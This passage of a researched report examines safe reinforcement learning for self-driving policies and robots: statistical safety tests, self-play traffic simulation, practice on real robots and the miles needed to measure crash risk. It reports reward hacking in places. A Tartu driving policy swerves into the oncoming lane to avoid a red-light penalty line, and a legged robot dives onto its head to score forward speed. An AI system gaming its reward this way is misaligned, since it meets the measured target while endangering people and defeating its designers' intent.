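The series of tests must also start from a safe policy. In their experiments, Tangri and Calliess allowed a further 0.025 for the chance that the first policy was unsafe, so the total chance of ever deploying a policy over the limit was at most 10%. That would be high for a fleet of cars. However, reducing the 0.075 allowed for the tests to a hundredth of that value would require only about 2.4 times as many runs in the first test under the simplest schedule.

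### Three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In each, the "production" environment, where the policies finally had to work, was also a simulator. They deliberately made the training simulator more optimistic than the production one.

| Task | Cost of 1 for each | Cost limit | Change in the production environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: make a two-legged robot run | Step faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Stronger motors, usually less mass and damping |
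| PointGoal: reach a goal among hazards | Step in a hazard zone or by a wall | 8 | Stronger motors, less damping, actions delayed by one step |
| IcyLake: cross a 4 × 4 grid | Visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |

Each method ran with 20 random seeds, and all methods started from the same safe policies. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which learned directly in the production environment, earned the most reward but often ran policies that broke the cost limit. CPO bounds how far an update can exceed that limit in the worst case, but it does not prevent updates from exceeding it.

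Dejavu kept within its permitted failure rate on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, HCPI and SPiDR. HCPI hardly improved on its starting policy, although it used slightly more production data than Dejavu on the two robot tasks. SPiDR used no production data for training, but Tangri and Calliess tuned its penalty for each task by trying several values on three versions of the production environment. On a real machine, those trials would involve running untested policies.

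Twenty seeds are too few to check that failure rate closely. If the true failure rate were 10%, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no failures in 20 series.

The experiments also broke one of the guarantee's assumptions, that the weights never exceed the clip. The weights average 1 before clipping, as in the junction example, but after clipping they averaged 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, so the test could underestimate costs. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the estimate could be up to 20 too low, four times the limit of 5. The real shortfall was probably much smaller, because clipping has least effect early in a run, when discounted costs count most. Strictly, the guarantee does not cover these results, so the evidence that the policies were safe comes from separate runs in which Tangri and Calliess measured the policies' costs.

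### How much data a real road would need

On HalfCheetahVelocity, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps per seed. At ten steps a second, that is about 11 days of continuous driving. A fleet of 100 cars could collect this much data in under three hours of ordinary trips, so a large operator could gather it more easily than a laboratory with one robot.

Much of the data is needed to rule out rare runs with very high costs. The highest possible X on this task is about 272, while the limit is 5, so m is only 0.018. Even with the largest bet that Dejavu allows, a run with no cost raises the gambler's capital by less than 1%. A candidate with no cost on any run would still need about 350 runs of 1,000 steps to pass with an allowance of 0.0375.

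A limit on collisions would require far more data. Suppose each run ends at its first collision and the limit is one collision in 1,000 runs. With the same clip and allowance, a candidate would need nearly 18,000 runs, even if none contained a collision. For a limit of one in a million, it would need nearly 18 million. The limit also applies only to the average cost, which can stay within the limit even when rare disasters occur.

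The guarantee assumes that runs are independent and that the environment never changes. Real trips share weather, roadworks and traffic, so 1,000 trips on one icy morning provide less information than 1,000 trips spread over a year. A candidate that passes on summer recordings may first encounter ice in December. Thomas and colleagues similarly warn that HCPI's guarantees become approximate if conditions change.

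The new policy may change how other people behave in traffic. The recordings include people's reactions to the baseline during each trip, and the weights account for these reactions when estimating how the candidate would perform. But if pedestrians learn over several months that the new cars always give way, they may step into the road more often, and recordings made before the update don't include that behaviour.

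## Does success in simulated traffic carry over to real traffic?

Recordings can't show how people will respond to a policy that has never driven. A simulator can, but only if its road users respond as real people would. Researchers disagree about how close the match has to be. Some expect a policy to cope with almost anyone it meets once it has driven far enough in varied enough simulated traffic. Others expect it to adapt to the particular road users in its simulator, like the agent in the earlier example that turns across cyclists because simulated cyclists always brake. Domain randomization can't settle the question, because human behaviour can't be reduced to a short list of settings to vary.

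### From recorded traffic to self-play

Some earlier work used recorded traffic. Waymo's BC-SAC combined imitation of human drivers with reinforcement learning in scenes built from driving logs. It was meant to make driving more robust in safety-critical scenarios, according to *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi.

Recorded vehicles, such as those in TakeVLA's reconstructed scenes, can't react to the policy. A vehicle that enters five seconds into the recording may also appear on top of the policy's car if that car is no longer where the human driver was. Xiaomi's simulator therefore adds a late vehicle only if the policy's car is within five metres of the human driver's recorded position, points in nearly the same direction and leaves room for the new vehicle.

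Other simulators control the traffic with rules. The usual choice in driving benchmarks is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the highest acceleration, v₀ the target speed and s* the gap the vehicle tries to keep. Suppose a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 15 m/s, and the vehicle and the one ahead are both travelling at 10 m/s, with a desired gap of 16 metres. At a gap of 32 metres the vehicle accelerates at 0.55 m/s², at 16 metres it slows at 0.2 m/s², and at 8 metres it brakes at 3.2 m/s². Such a vehicle is easy to predict. But the formula has no term for a car pulling out of a side road, so the IDM vehicle reacts only once that car is in front of it.

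In self-play, one network drives every vehicle in the simulator. At each step, it chooses an action for each vehicle based on that vehicle's own view of the scene and its own goal, and each vehicle receives its own reward. Training pools the vehicles' experience to update the network, so a scene with 32 vehicles supplies 32 drivers' worth of practice. The traffic becomes more skilful as the network improves, and nobody has to write rules for the other drivers or demonstrate how to drive.

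Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented Gigaflow in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (February 2025). *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gigaflow covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a long test it drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. The same paper gives Gigaflow's scores on several benchmarks.

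The 3 million kilometres come from a self-play test, so they measure how well copies of Gigaflow avoid one another. Its results in other simulators are better evidence of transfer. When IDM controlled the other vehicles in short scenes from Waymo's recordings, Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenes and a replay of the human driver in 0.61%.

These scenes last about nine seconds, so Gigaflow had a collision roughly every half hour of driving. By the same calculation, the human drivers would have crashed every 25 minutes, which they didn't, so most of the collisions must come from flaws in the test, such as scenes in which one vehicle appears inside another. The benchmark suggests that Gigaflow can cope with vehicles that drive differently from it, but it is far too crude to confirm a rate as low as one incident in 3 million kilometres. Gigaflow also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three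 sets of CARLA routes, though it had trained on maps derived from CARLA's.

### Copies that agree with one another

A policy that never hits copies of itself might still hit a human driver, because it can learn a convention that people don't follow. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap between parked vans from opposite ends. Copies of one policy could settle on the rule that the faster car goes first. They would never collide, and they would earn exactly as much reward as copies that followed the local priority rule, so the reward would not steer training toward the human convention. When such a policy meets a person who follows the priority rule, the two rules will sometimes differ on which car goes first, and then either both cars go or both wait.

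Distelzweig and colleagues tested for this problem in May 2026. They trained planners by self-play for up to 100 billion agent steps, or about 317 years of driving summed over all vehicles. This took around 20 hours on eight graphics cards. The simple version of the reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road.

They then tested one trained planner in traffic controlled by copies of itself, by IDM, by SMART (a model that learned to imitate recorded human traffic), or by replaying the recordings. They used 1,000 scenes selected for heavy interaction, such as merges and unprotected turns, and 1,000 random ones. The test counted only at-fault collisions, such as driving into a vehicle ahead. For comparison, the last column gives the results of PDM, a rule-based planner that tries 15 variations of lane following and picks the best.

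| Who controls the other vehicles | Self-play planner, interactive scenes | Self-play planner, random scenes | PDM, interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Replayed recordings | 21.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

In interactive scenes, the self-play planner had eight times as many at-fault collisions among IDM vehicles as among copies of itself, and nine times as many among SMART vehicles. PDM's rate at most doubled across the same three kinds of traffic, so more dangerous traffic can't be the whole explanation. However, PDM reached its goal in only 25% of the interactive scenes with IDM vehicles, compared with 80% for the self-play planner, and a car that mostly waits has fewer chances to hit anything.

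The 21.2% figure overstates the danger on a real road because replayed vehicles never brake for others, whereas most drivers do. SMART is probably the best stand-in for human drivers. On a standard measure of realism, it scored 0.74 in the interactive scenes, compared with 0.80 for the recorded traffic and 0.64 for the self-play planner.

More training did not steadily reduce the planner's collision rate among IDM vehicles. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions saved at different stages of training, that rate stayed about ten times as high as the rate among copies of the planner. A more elaborate reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

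The self-play planner also drove in traffic with three driving styles. It caused collisions in 0.9% of interactive scenes among aggressive drivers, 3.4% among normal ones and 5.9% among cautious ones. The rate was probably lowest among aggressive drivers because they were the most similar to the traffic the planner had trained in. Much like the planner, they had learned with little penalty for collisions and none for discomfort.

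These results come from a simulator without traffic lights or stop signs. They show that a self-play planner can overfit to copies of itself, but the gap could be much larger or smaller with real people.

### Right of way in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues reported on self-play policies that they eventually want to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained the policies on a detailed map with 436 km of the city's lanes. The network they studied more closely completed 57 years of simulated driving.

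One of the tests by Sisask and colleagues resembles the narrow-gap example. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. Both cars ran the same policy, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes the main-road car gave way, whereas a person driving it would expect the side-road car to wait. When the researchers hid the line from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, so the policy evidently relied on something else to determine which car went first.

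The policy also relied on other drivers in CARLA, where the surrounding vehicles were rule-based. It would start to pass one vehicle while another was approaching. It and the oncoming vehicle would both brake, and neither would then make room. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it did not give way at a four-way stop.

The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the policy lost reward for crossing that line. The policy sometimes avoided this penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving round the line. This kind of exploit, known as reward hacking, explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined. The other 84% were counted because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

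The policy also ignored stop signs, but this is weak evidence about self-play. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues deliberately gave no reward for stopping. In 62% of 117 violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

During training, pedestrians walked along fixed paths, and the reward had no term for letting them cross. The policy stopped in 39% of the 64 test scenes with a person waiting at a crossing. When the person was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of cases and usually passed behind them in the rest.

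Some of these faults have simple remedies, such as a penalty for driving through the junction on red. Failures to give way are harder to fix, because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. They think larger networks and longer training may also help. Their networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and the better of their two collided in 2.20% of the Waymo scenes, about five times Gigaflow's rate.

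### More varied or more human traffic

Gigaflow addresses the problem of identical copies by giving every vehicle random weights for the parts of its reward at the start of each run. The vehicle receives these weights as an input, so one network can produce many kinds of drivers. A vehicle with a low weight on collisions drives recklessly, while one with a high weight on comfort brakes early. The planners that Distelzweig and colleagues found inadequate had fixed rewards, so their failure is not evidence against Gigaflow. Distelzweig and colleagues call Gigaflow's method highly effective, but point to the enormous amount of training it requires and the work of choosing ranges for the weights.

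The Tartu policies also trained with random reward weights, and the drivers became more varied. Pairs of vehicles that both had a very low weight on collisions made up 1% of the pairs on the road but 8% of the collisions. But the policy got the right of way wrong. The weights change how much a vehicle is penalized for crashing or leaving its lane, but no term in the reward concerned who should go first, so reckless and careful drivers could all share the same mistaken convention.

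Human driving data can supply the missing convention. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, keep self-play but add a reference model trained on recorded human driving. For every vehicle at every step, the model gives the probability that a person would take each action. Training then penalises the policy π for departing from the reference model:

penalty = β × sum over actions of π(action) × ln[π(action) / reference(action)]

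The weight β sets how strongly training pulls the policy toward human behaviour. Suppose people at a junction wait 90% of the time and go 10%. A policy that goes 80% of the time has a sum of 1.36, while one that goes 20% of the time has a sum of 0.04. If two conventions earn equal reward among copies of the policy, training therefore favours the one closer to human behaviour.

On Waymo's test of realistic traffic, the anchored policy (SPACeR) scored 0.741, ordinary self-play 0.710 and the best imitation model 0.766. With 32 attempts at each scene, SPACeR's closest attempt was on average 4.1 metres off the recorded paths, compared with 12.7 metres for ordinary self-play. SPACeR also collided less than the imitation models. The reference model need not be good, since one that scored only 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73.

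Chang and colleagues built SPACeR mainly to supply simulated traffic for testing other planners. Its results show that it drives more like humans than ordinary self-play does, but they don't measure how often it would collide with a human driver. The realism score is also imperfect. In one scene, SPACeR lost points for driving safely straight on because the recorded car had turned into a car park.

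Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, rely on variety instead and use no human demonstrations. They fill real maps with parked cars, crash scenes, construction zones, jaywalking pedestrians and rule-based vehicles, alongside copies of the policy. They also mix different policies in training, because copies of one policy tend to develop the same habits. One resulting policy ranked first on both a standard driving benchmark and a harder one with unusual situations. It also drove on the left without specific instruction. Wu and colleagues describe their simulated traffic as competitive in realism with the best self-play anchored to human data, which suggests that enough variety can replace some of the human data.

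However, benchmark scores need careful interpretation. Distelzweig and colleagues found that lane following with collision checks nearly solves the standard benchmark, whose reactive traffic consists of IDM vehicles. Xiaomi's policy outscored the replayed human driver on that benchmark, but the replay is easy to beat in reactive traffic. Its score falls from 93.5 to 80.3 when IDM vehicles replace the recorded ones, because a recording can't respond to them.

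### Two runs on real roads

Xiaomi has put DriveRL, a policy trained with self-play, into real traffic. DriveRL receives a list of nearby vehicles, a local map and points to drive towards. It is the teacher for *DriveZero*, a planner that uses only camera input. For the road version, the engineers trained DriveRL on scenes from Xiaomi's own logs, which supplied starting positions and goals. Copies of the policy controlled some of the other vehicles. The training data also included errors from the cars' real sensors.

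*DriveZero* reports that DriveRL ran on a small fleet and drove in dense traffic on an urban road, with a video as evidence. The video shows that the policy handled dense traffic at least once, but not how often a safety driver had to step in or whether self-play made any difference. The paper gives no distance, number of takeovers or list of failures for this deployment. In simulation, self-play helped only a little, which Xiaomi's engineers attributed to the IDM traffic in the benchmark.

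*Sim2Real-AD* gives numbers, but for much easier driving. Its policy learned in CARLA, without self-play, and then drove a full-sized Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, on one day in December 2025. The engineers spent about half an hour calibrating the van and did no further training. It had 20 attempts at each of three tasks, at no more than 15 km/h:

| Task | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a car | 18 | 2, by takeover or by getting stuck |
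| Pass a parked vehicle with traffic cones | 16 | 4, by takeover or by getting stuck |
| Obey a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 | 5, including 4 takeovers |

The results give the number of attempts but not the distance driven. With four takeovers in 20 attempts at the stop sign, the true takeover rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, drove the same van with the same camera and steering system. It succeeded in only 14, 5 and 2 attempts, and the safety driver took over in 16 of the 20 runs at the stop sign. The difference must come largely from what the two policies learned in simulation. So behavior learned in a simulator, including bad behavior, can carry over to a real vehicle.

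But these trials can't show how much performance the better policy lost in moving from simulation to real roads. In CARLA, with its deployable camera view, it completed only 27% of its test runs in the town where it had trained, and between 0 and 10% in four unfamiliar towns. It did better in Madison because the tasks there were short and simple. The van met one other road user or obstacle at a time, so the trials tested its camera and steering more than its handling of traffic.

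### The measurement that would settle it

Neither run settles the dispute between the two sides. That would require measuring takeovers and at-fault collisions per kilometre for a frozen policy, trained only in simulation, on roads it has never seen in any form. If engineers retrain the policy after each takeover, the test roads become training data. A drive through Tartu by a policy trained on the map of Tartu would be useful, but it would not test the policy on unfamiliar roads. Commercial robotaxi records can't settle the dispute either, because they cover complete driving systems and do not isolate what a policy learned in simulation.

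Takeovers would provide evidence sooner than collisions because they are more frequent. If a policy drives n kilometres without an event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per kilometre. Driving 10,000 kilometres without a takeover would therefore put the rate below about one per 3,300 kilometres. Confirming a rate below one at-fault collision per 3 million kilometres would take 9 million kilometres without one, or 300 days for a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day. But takeovers alone aren't enough, because a nervous safety driver intervenes more often than a relaxed one, and nobody knows for certain what would have happened without the intervention.

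Settling the dispute might take much less driving. Engineers could run the same frozen policy in simulated versions of the test roads, once among copies of itself and once among traffic generated by a model such as SMART, and compare both predictions with what happens on the real roads. In the interactive scenes that Distelzweig and colleagues used, the two predictions differed by a factor of nine. If they differed as much on ordinary roads, a few dozen real events would be enough to show which was closer.

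## Does practice on real robots add enough to justify its failures?

Robots are better suited than cars on streets to testing how much real-world learning helps and what damage it causes, because when a legged robot falls or an arm drops a part, someone can repair the damage, reset the scene and try again.

The main argument for real practice is again that simulators leave too much out. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) point out in *SLAC* that an accurate simulator can take months to tune, and that sponges, pen marks and poured water are still very hard to simulate. But SPiDR's policies kept a real race car and a four-legged robot within their limits without any learning on either machine. To justify the damage it causes, real practice therefore has to provide something that simulation could not.

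### Legged robots

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, from scratch on five surfaces: foam tiles, a memory-foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a sloping trail. It learned to walk on each in about 20 minutes. On the foam tiles, where they repeated the training four times, the robot could inch forward after five minutes. After ten it took large steps but couldn't keep its balance, and after 15 it walked more conservatively and stayed upright.

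Smith and colleagues restricted each joint to a small range around a crouched starting pose, because a lower crouch had led to fewer failures in early trials. The robot wore a protective shell, and people lifted it back whenever it left the training area. When it tilted by more than 30 degrees, the run ended and a separate policy stood it up again. The software must have detected each of these tilts to trigger the reset, but they don't report how many times the robot fell.

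One early failure came from the reward, which measured forward speed from the robot's own point of view. The robot learned to dive onto its head because the fall counted as fast forward movement. A simulator could have exposed this mistake without a real fall.

The experiment also doesn't show that walking requires practice on a real robot. Smith and colleagues mention that the same model of robot had earlier walked on many real surfaces using a controller trained entirely in simulation in about a day. The best case for learning on the spot is the mulch, where the robot sank until half of each leg was buried and learned to kick its front feet up and dig itself forward.

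Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted falls in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*. They gave an A1 a recovery controller that took over when the robot's body was too high or too low, leaned by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast.

| Task | Real practice | Result | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk efficiently | 45 minutes | 34% less energy than the standard trot | 0 |
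| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | Feet 40.9% closer than in the standard gait | 0 |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | Up to four jumps before losing balance, instead of two | Fewer than 5 |

Only the balancing policy had trained in simulation first, so only its results show what practice on the real robot added to simulation. The policy gained two jumps, and the robot fell up to four times in the process. The recovery controller also controlled the robot for most of that practice, though its share of the steps dropped from 82.5% to 67.5%. For efficient walking, its share dropped from 20% to almost zero.

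The robot didn't fall in the 74 minutes of the two walking tasks, which is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule this is compatible with a true rate of one fall every 25 minutes. The count also leaves out some of the preparation. Yang and colleagues adjusted the takeover thresholds on the real robot while it followed a random policy, until the controller could prevent falls, and they don't report how often it fell during this tuning.

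Their simulations show two ways to reduce falls further. Stricter thresholds cut falls from 335 to 275 but reduced the reward by more than half. Checking a third of a second ahead before handing control back to the learner cut falls from 551 to 204 and reduced the reward by only about 6%. On the real robot, however, they had to leave out the look-ahead because it required too much computation.

### Arms that learn from human corrections

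The most impressive gains come from HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to teach robot arms to assemble electronics and furniture, among other tasks. A person first demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot then practises, and the person can take control with a 3D mouse to correct it. The algorithm learns from these corrections and from a reward for completing the task.

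Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of practice, but fitting a timing belt onto pulleys took six. Each finished policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test runs, which puts the true failure rate below about 3%. Policies that imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of runs on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for the policies that had practiced.

For most tasks, the imitation policies also ran on the real robot, with a similar number of corrections, so the result shows that reinforcement learning made much better use of the same robot time. It doesn't show whether real practice beats simulation, because Luo and colleagues didn't test a policy trained in simulation. Training such a policy would have been difficult for some tasks. In one task, the robot uses a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower, and the whip's motion through the air is extremely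 hard to model.

The corrections were essential for some tasks. Without them, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, the success rate fell to 48% for inserting a memory module into a computer and to zero for fitting a car dashboard panel. The robot still flipped an object in a pan successfully every time.

The damage done during practice is much less clear. Luo and colleagues report the share of time a person was in control, which fell to zero by the end of training, but this is a poor measure of danger because people also stepped in when the robot was merely stuck. They report no count of collisions, dropped parts or excessive forces. The controller limited contact forces, and the computer the robot assembled started up afterwards, so its delicate parts evidently survived. The robot presumably knocked the Jenga tower over many times during its 75 minutes of practice,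 when nobody corrected it.

*ReF-HIL*, a September 2026 method that also learns from human corrections, has the same gap. Its evaluation on five real tasks measures success, human intervention and speed, but does not measure harm directly. Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that a robot can behave unsafely while completing its task, so a high success rate is not in itself evidence of safety. They also find a shortage of safety benchmarks designed for robot arms.

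### Safer actions learned in simulation

Hu and colleagues use a simulator to make real practice safer. Their method, SLAC, first trains a two-armed wheeled robot in a rough simulation that takes less than 20 minutes to build. There the robot learns a set of actions rather than the final task. Each action has five components with four possible settings each, which gives 1,024 combinations. Training rewards each component for controlling one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, while disturbing the others as little as possible. It also penalises collisions, excessive force, and large or sudden movements.

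On the real robot, a second policy learns which of these actions to choose. Each action lasts five seconds, so the policy makes only 600 choices in 50 minutes of practice. Without SLAC, a policy that sets all 17 of the robot's controls ten times a second has to make 30,000 choices in the same time.

Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three other methods on four tasks: wiping a whiteboard, wiping it around an obstacle, pushing rubbish into a tray, and sweeping rubbish into a bag the robot holds. They tested each method ten times on each task.

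| Method | Real practice per task | Successes in 40 test runs | Safety violations in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 50 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| RLPD, practice combined with simulation data | 50 minutes | 9 | 130 |
| SERL, practice from scratch | 50 minutes | 0 | 45 |
| Frozen policy from simulation | None | 8 | No practice |

RLPD had 130 safety violations, about one every 90 seconds, and succeeded in only one more test run than the frozen policy, so practice on the real robot was worth very little with RLPD. SLAC had five violations, one every 40 minutes, and succeeded in 25 more test runs than the frozen policy. All five happened at the whiteboard, four of them in the task with the obstacle.

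This is the best evidence that real practice can be worth its failures, but it has weaknesses. The frozen policy came from a rough simulator, although Hu and colleagues added the task's objects and rewards to it. A more accurate simulator might have produced a better frozen policy, but building it would have taken the months of work that SLAC is meant to avoid. SLAC also uses a different set of actions from the frozen policy, so practice may not explain the whole improvement. Hu and colleagues counted violations only during practice, so it is unknown which finished policy was safer.

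### Learning that continues after transfer

A more direct test is to compare one simulation-trained policy before and after real practice. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with an industrial arm that had to grasp a small box. Before practice, the policy succeeded in 20% of its real grasp attempts. After 100 practice runs of at most 20 seconds each, or about half an hour in total, it succeeded in 60%.

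The improvement is less certain than it looks, because it may amount to only two more successful grasps. The results cover five training seeds, and every success rate in the experiment is a multiple of 20%, as would happen with one test grasp per seed.

Their method limits how much practice can change the policy. It adds this penalty to the training loss:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (new value − old value)²

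F measures how important a weight was to the policy's behaviour in simulation. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if F is 10, but only 0.0005 if F is 0.1. Practice therefore mostly changes the weights that mattered least, which helps the policy keep its general skills.

In a simpler task, the arm had to reach a target and hold its position there. When Josifovski and colleagues let the policy adapt for reward alone, it sped up, overshot the target and ran into its joint limits, and it didn't recover. Adding a safety cost kept the policy within its average limit, but without a penalty on changing weights it got worse at targets it wasn't practising. Only the version with both did better than the frozen policy on all the targets combined.

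The arm stopped whenever it reached a joint limit, so each violation was a separate event. But Josifovski and colleagues report the average cost per step, which doesn't show how many times the arm stopped during practice.

### Fewer hazards without trial and error

In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved safety on real robots without doing reinforcement learning on them. They started with a vision-language-action model that could already do the tasks, and left it unchanged. A second network, the risk predictor, estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it will come, with separate estimates for hazards to the robot, such as collisions, and to objects, such as drops. About once a second, a small policy trained in simulation uses these estimates to choose whether to continue, save the current position as safe, or move the arm back to a saved position. After a move back,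 the vision-language-action model tries again, and the second attempt may go differently because the model picks its actions partly at random.

Lou and colleagues tested the system on two real arms, with 25 runs each of folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, while the success rate stayed about the same. In simulation, with one of the models, the share of runs with a hazard to the robot fell from 20.8% to 5.2%, and the share with a hazard to an object fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. When the model tried a new action from where it was instead of moving back first, the shares fell only to 16.6% and 13.5%.

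SafeLoop still needed experience from the real machine. Lou and colleagues retrained the risk predictor on labelled images of real runs, some of which presumably showed hazards. They don't report how many hazards occurred while they collected the images, so readers can't tell how many SafeLoop avoided compared with trial and error. MESA had a similar weakness, because its records from the target environment had to include violations.

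SafeLoop also doesn't teach the robot a new skill. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that failures unrelated to hazards remain, and that moving the arm back cannot undo a drop. SafeLoop is therefore a strong alternative to practice when a robot can already do its task but does it dangerously. It would help little when the robot can't do the task, as in most of the frozen policy's whiteboard and rubbish runs in the SLAC experiments.

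### What changes on a street

Some of these lessons should apply to cars. Restricting the available actions before practice began made learning safer and faster, and practising for reward alone was dangerous. But failures would be more serious with cars than they were with these robots.

An A1 robot weighs 12.7 kilograms, so a fall from 30 centimetres releases about 37 joules. A 1,500-kilogram car moving at 30 km/h carries about 52,000 joules, roughly 1,400 times as much. A protective shell and foam tiles can absorb the energy of the robot's fall, but not the energy of the moving car.

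The safeguards also depend on slow or empty surroundings. A robot arm can stop while its operator thinks, whereas a safety driver may have less than a second to react. SafeLoop can return an arm to an earlier position because the table hasn't moved, but a car that reversed to where it was five seconds ago could hit the vehicle behind. The A1's recovery controller is designed to bring the robot to a balanced, stationary posture, but standing still is not always safe in traffic. A car at 30 km/h would travel 42 metres during one of SLAC's five-second actions. The action can still respond to the robot's position as it moves, but the policy that uses the camera image doesn't choose again until the action ends.

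Robots also practise the same short task hundreds of times from similar starting points. The robot arms in HIL-SERL could retry an insertion until it worked. A car can return to the same junction, but it won't meet the same pedestrians in the same places.

### An experiment that counts every failure

To settle the question for a particular robot and task, engineers could train one policy in simulation and copy it. One copy would stay frozen while the other practised on the real robot for a fixed time, with the same available actions and safeguards. Both would then do the same test runs. The engineers would count every fall, collision, use of excessive force and human intervention, including those that occurred while they were adjusting the safeguards. They would repeat the experiment with several training seeds.

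A third copy should receive the same amount of robot time, but without trial and error. The engineers could use that time to measure the robot and correct the simulator, or to collect images for a risk predictor like SafeLoop's. Without this copy, the experiment could show that real data help, but not that the robot has to explore to get them.

Suppose practice causes F harmful events, and lowers the chance of one in each later run from p₀ to p₁. If all such events are equally serious, practice has prevented more harm than it caused after n runs when:

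n × (p₀ − p₁) > F

If practice causes five harmful events and lowers the chance of one from 10% to 5% per run, it will on average have prevented as many as it caused after 100 runs. A factory with 100 identical arms could copy the practised policy to all of them and break even after one run each, so there is a strong argument for letting one robot fail in practice when many will use its policy. If practice improves success but leaves the chance of harm unchanged, it never makes up for the harm it caused, and the operator has to decide how many broken parts the extra success is worth.

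Reliably distinguishing a 10% chance of harm from a 5% chance would take about 430 test runs per policy. At 20 seconds a run, that is about two and a half hours of robot time, less than half the time HIL-SERL took to learn to fit the timing belt.

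## How much risk remains on public roads, and can it be measured?

Serious harm on public roads is much rarer than failure in a robot laboratory, so a research group with one car could drive for decades without learning how often it happens. Robotaxi fleets drive enough miles to measure part of this risk, and US regulators require their operators to report crashes.

### What a clean record proves

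Suppose a policy has the same chance p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance falls below 5%, a clean record would take surprising luck, so we can rule out such values with 95% confidence. The highest p that remains is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
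|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The four-legged robot that completed all ten of its trials with SPiDR could therefore still fail in one trial out of four. For large n, the formula gives almost the same result as the 3/n rule.

The same rule gives the distance needed to compare death rates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates in the press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a driving system would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would take about 40 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to 465 million miles. Showing that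 the system's death rate is at most a tenth of the national rate would take 2.9 billion miles without a death.

The number of miles required also grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) put the rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, and at that rate 272 million miles would be enough.

### What an average can hide

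A limit on average cost, such as Dejavu's, doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Suppose an operator allows an average cost of 0.1 per trip, with a cost of 1 for hard braking and 1,000 for a collision. Policy A brakes hard once in ten trips and never collides. Policy B never brakes hard but collides once in 10,000 trips. Both average 0.1 per trip, so both pass. Over a million trips, policy A brakes hard 100,000 times and policy B has 100 collisions.

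The average is also hard to measure when most of it comes from rare events. In 1,000 recorded trips, policy B has a 90% chance of no collisions. Its measured cost is then zero, which makes it look safer than policy A. If it has one collision, its measured cost is 1, ten times the limit.

The operator could instead limit the average over the worst 1% of trips, much as Han and Feng's caution level does. This average is 1 for policy A and 10 for policy B, so a limit between the two would reject the dangerous policy. A separate limit on collisions would also work. But with either limit, showing that collisions happen less than once in 10,000 trips still takes about 30,000 trips without a collision.

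### Waymo's own figures

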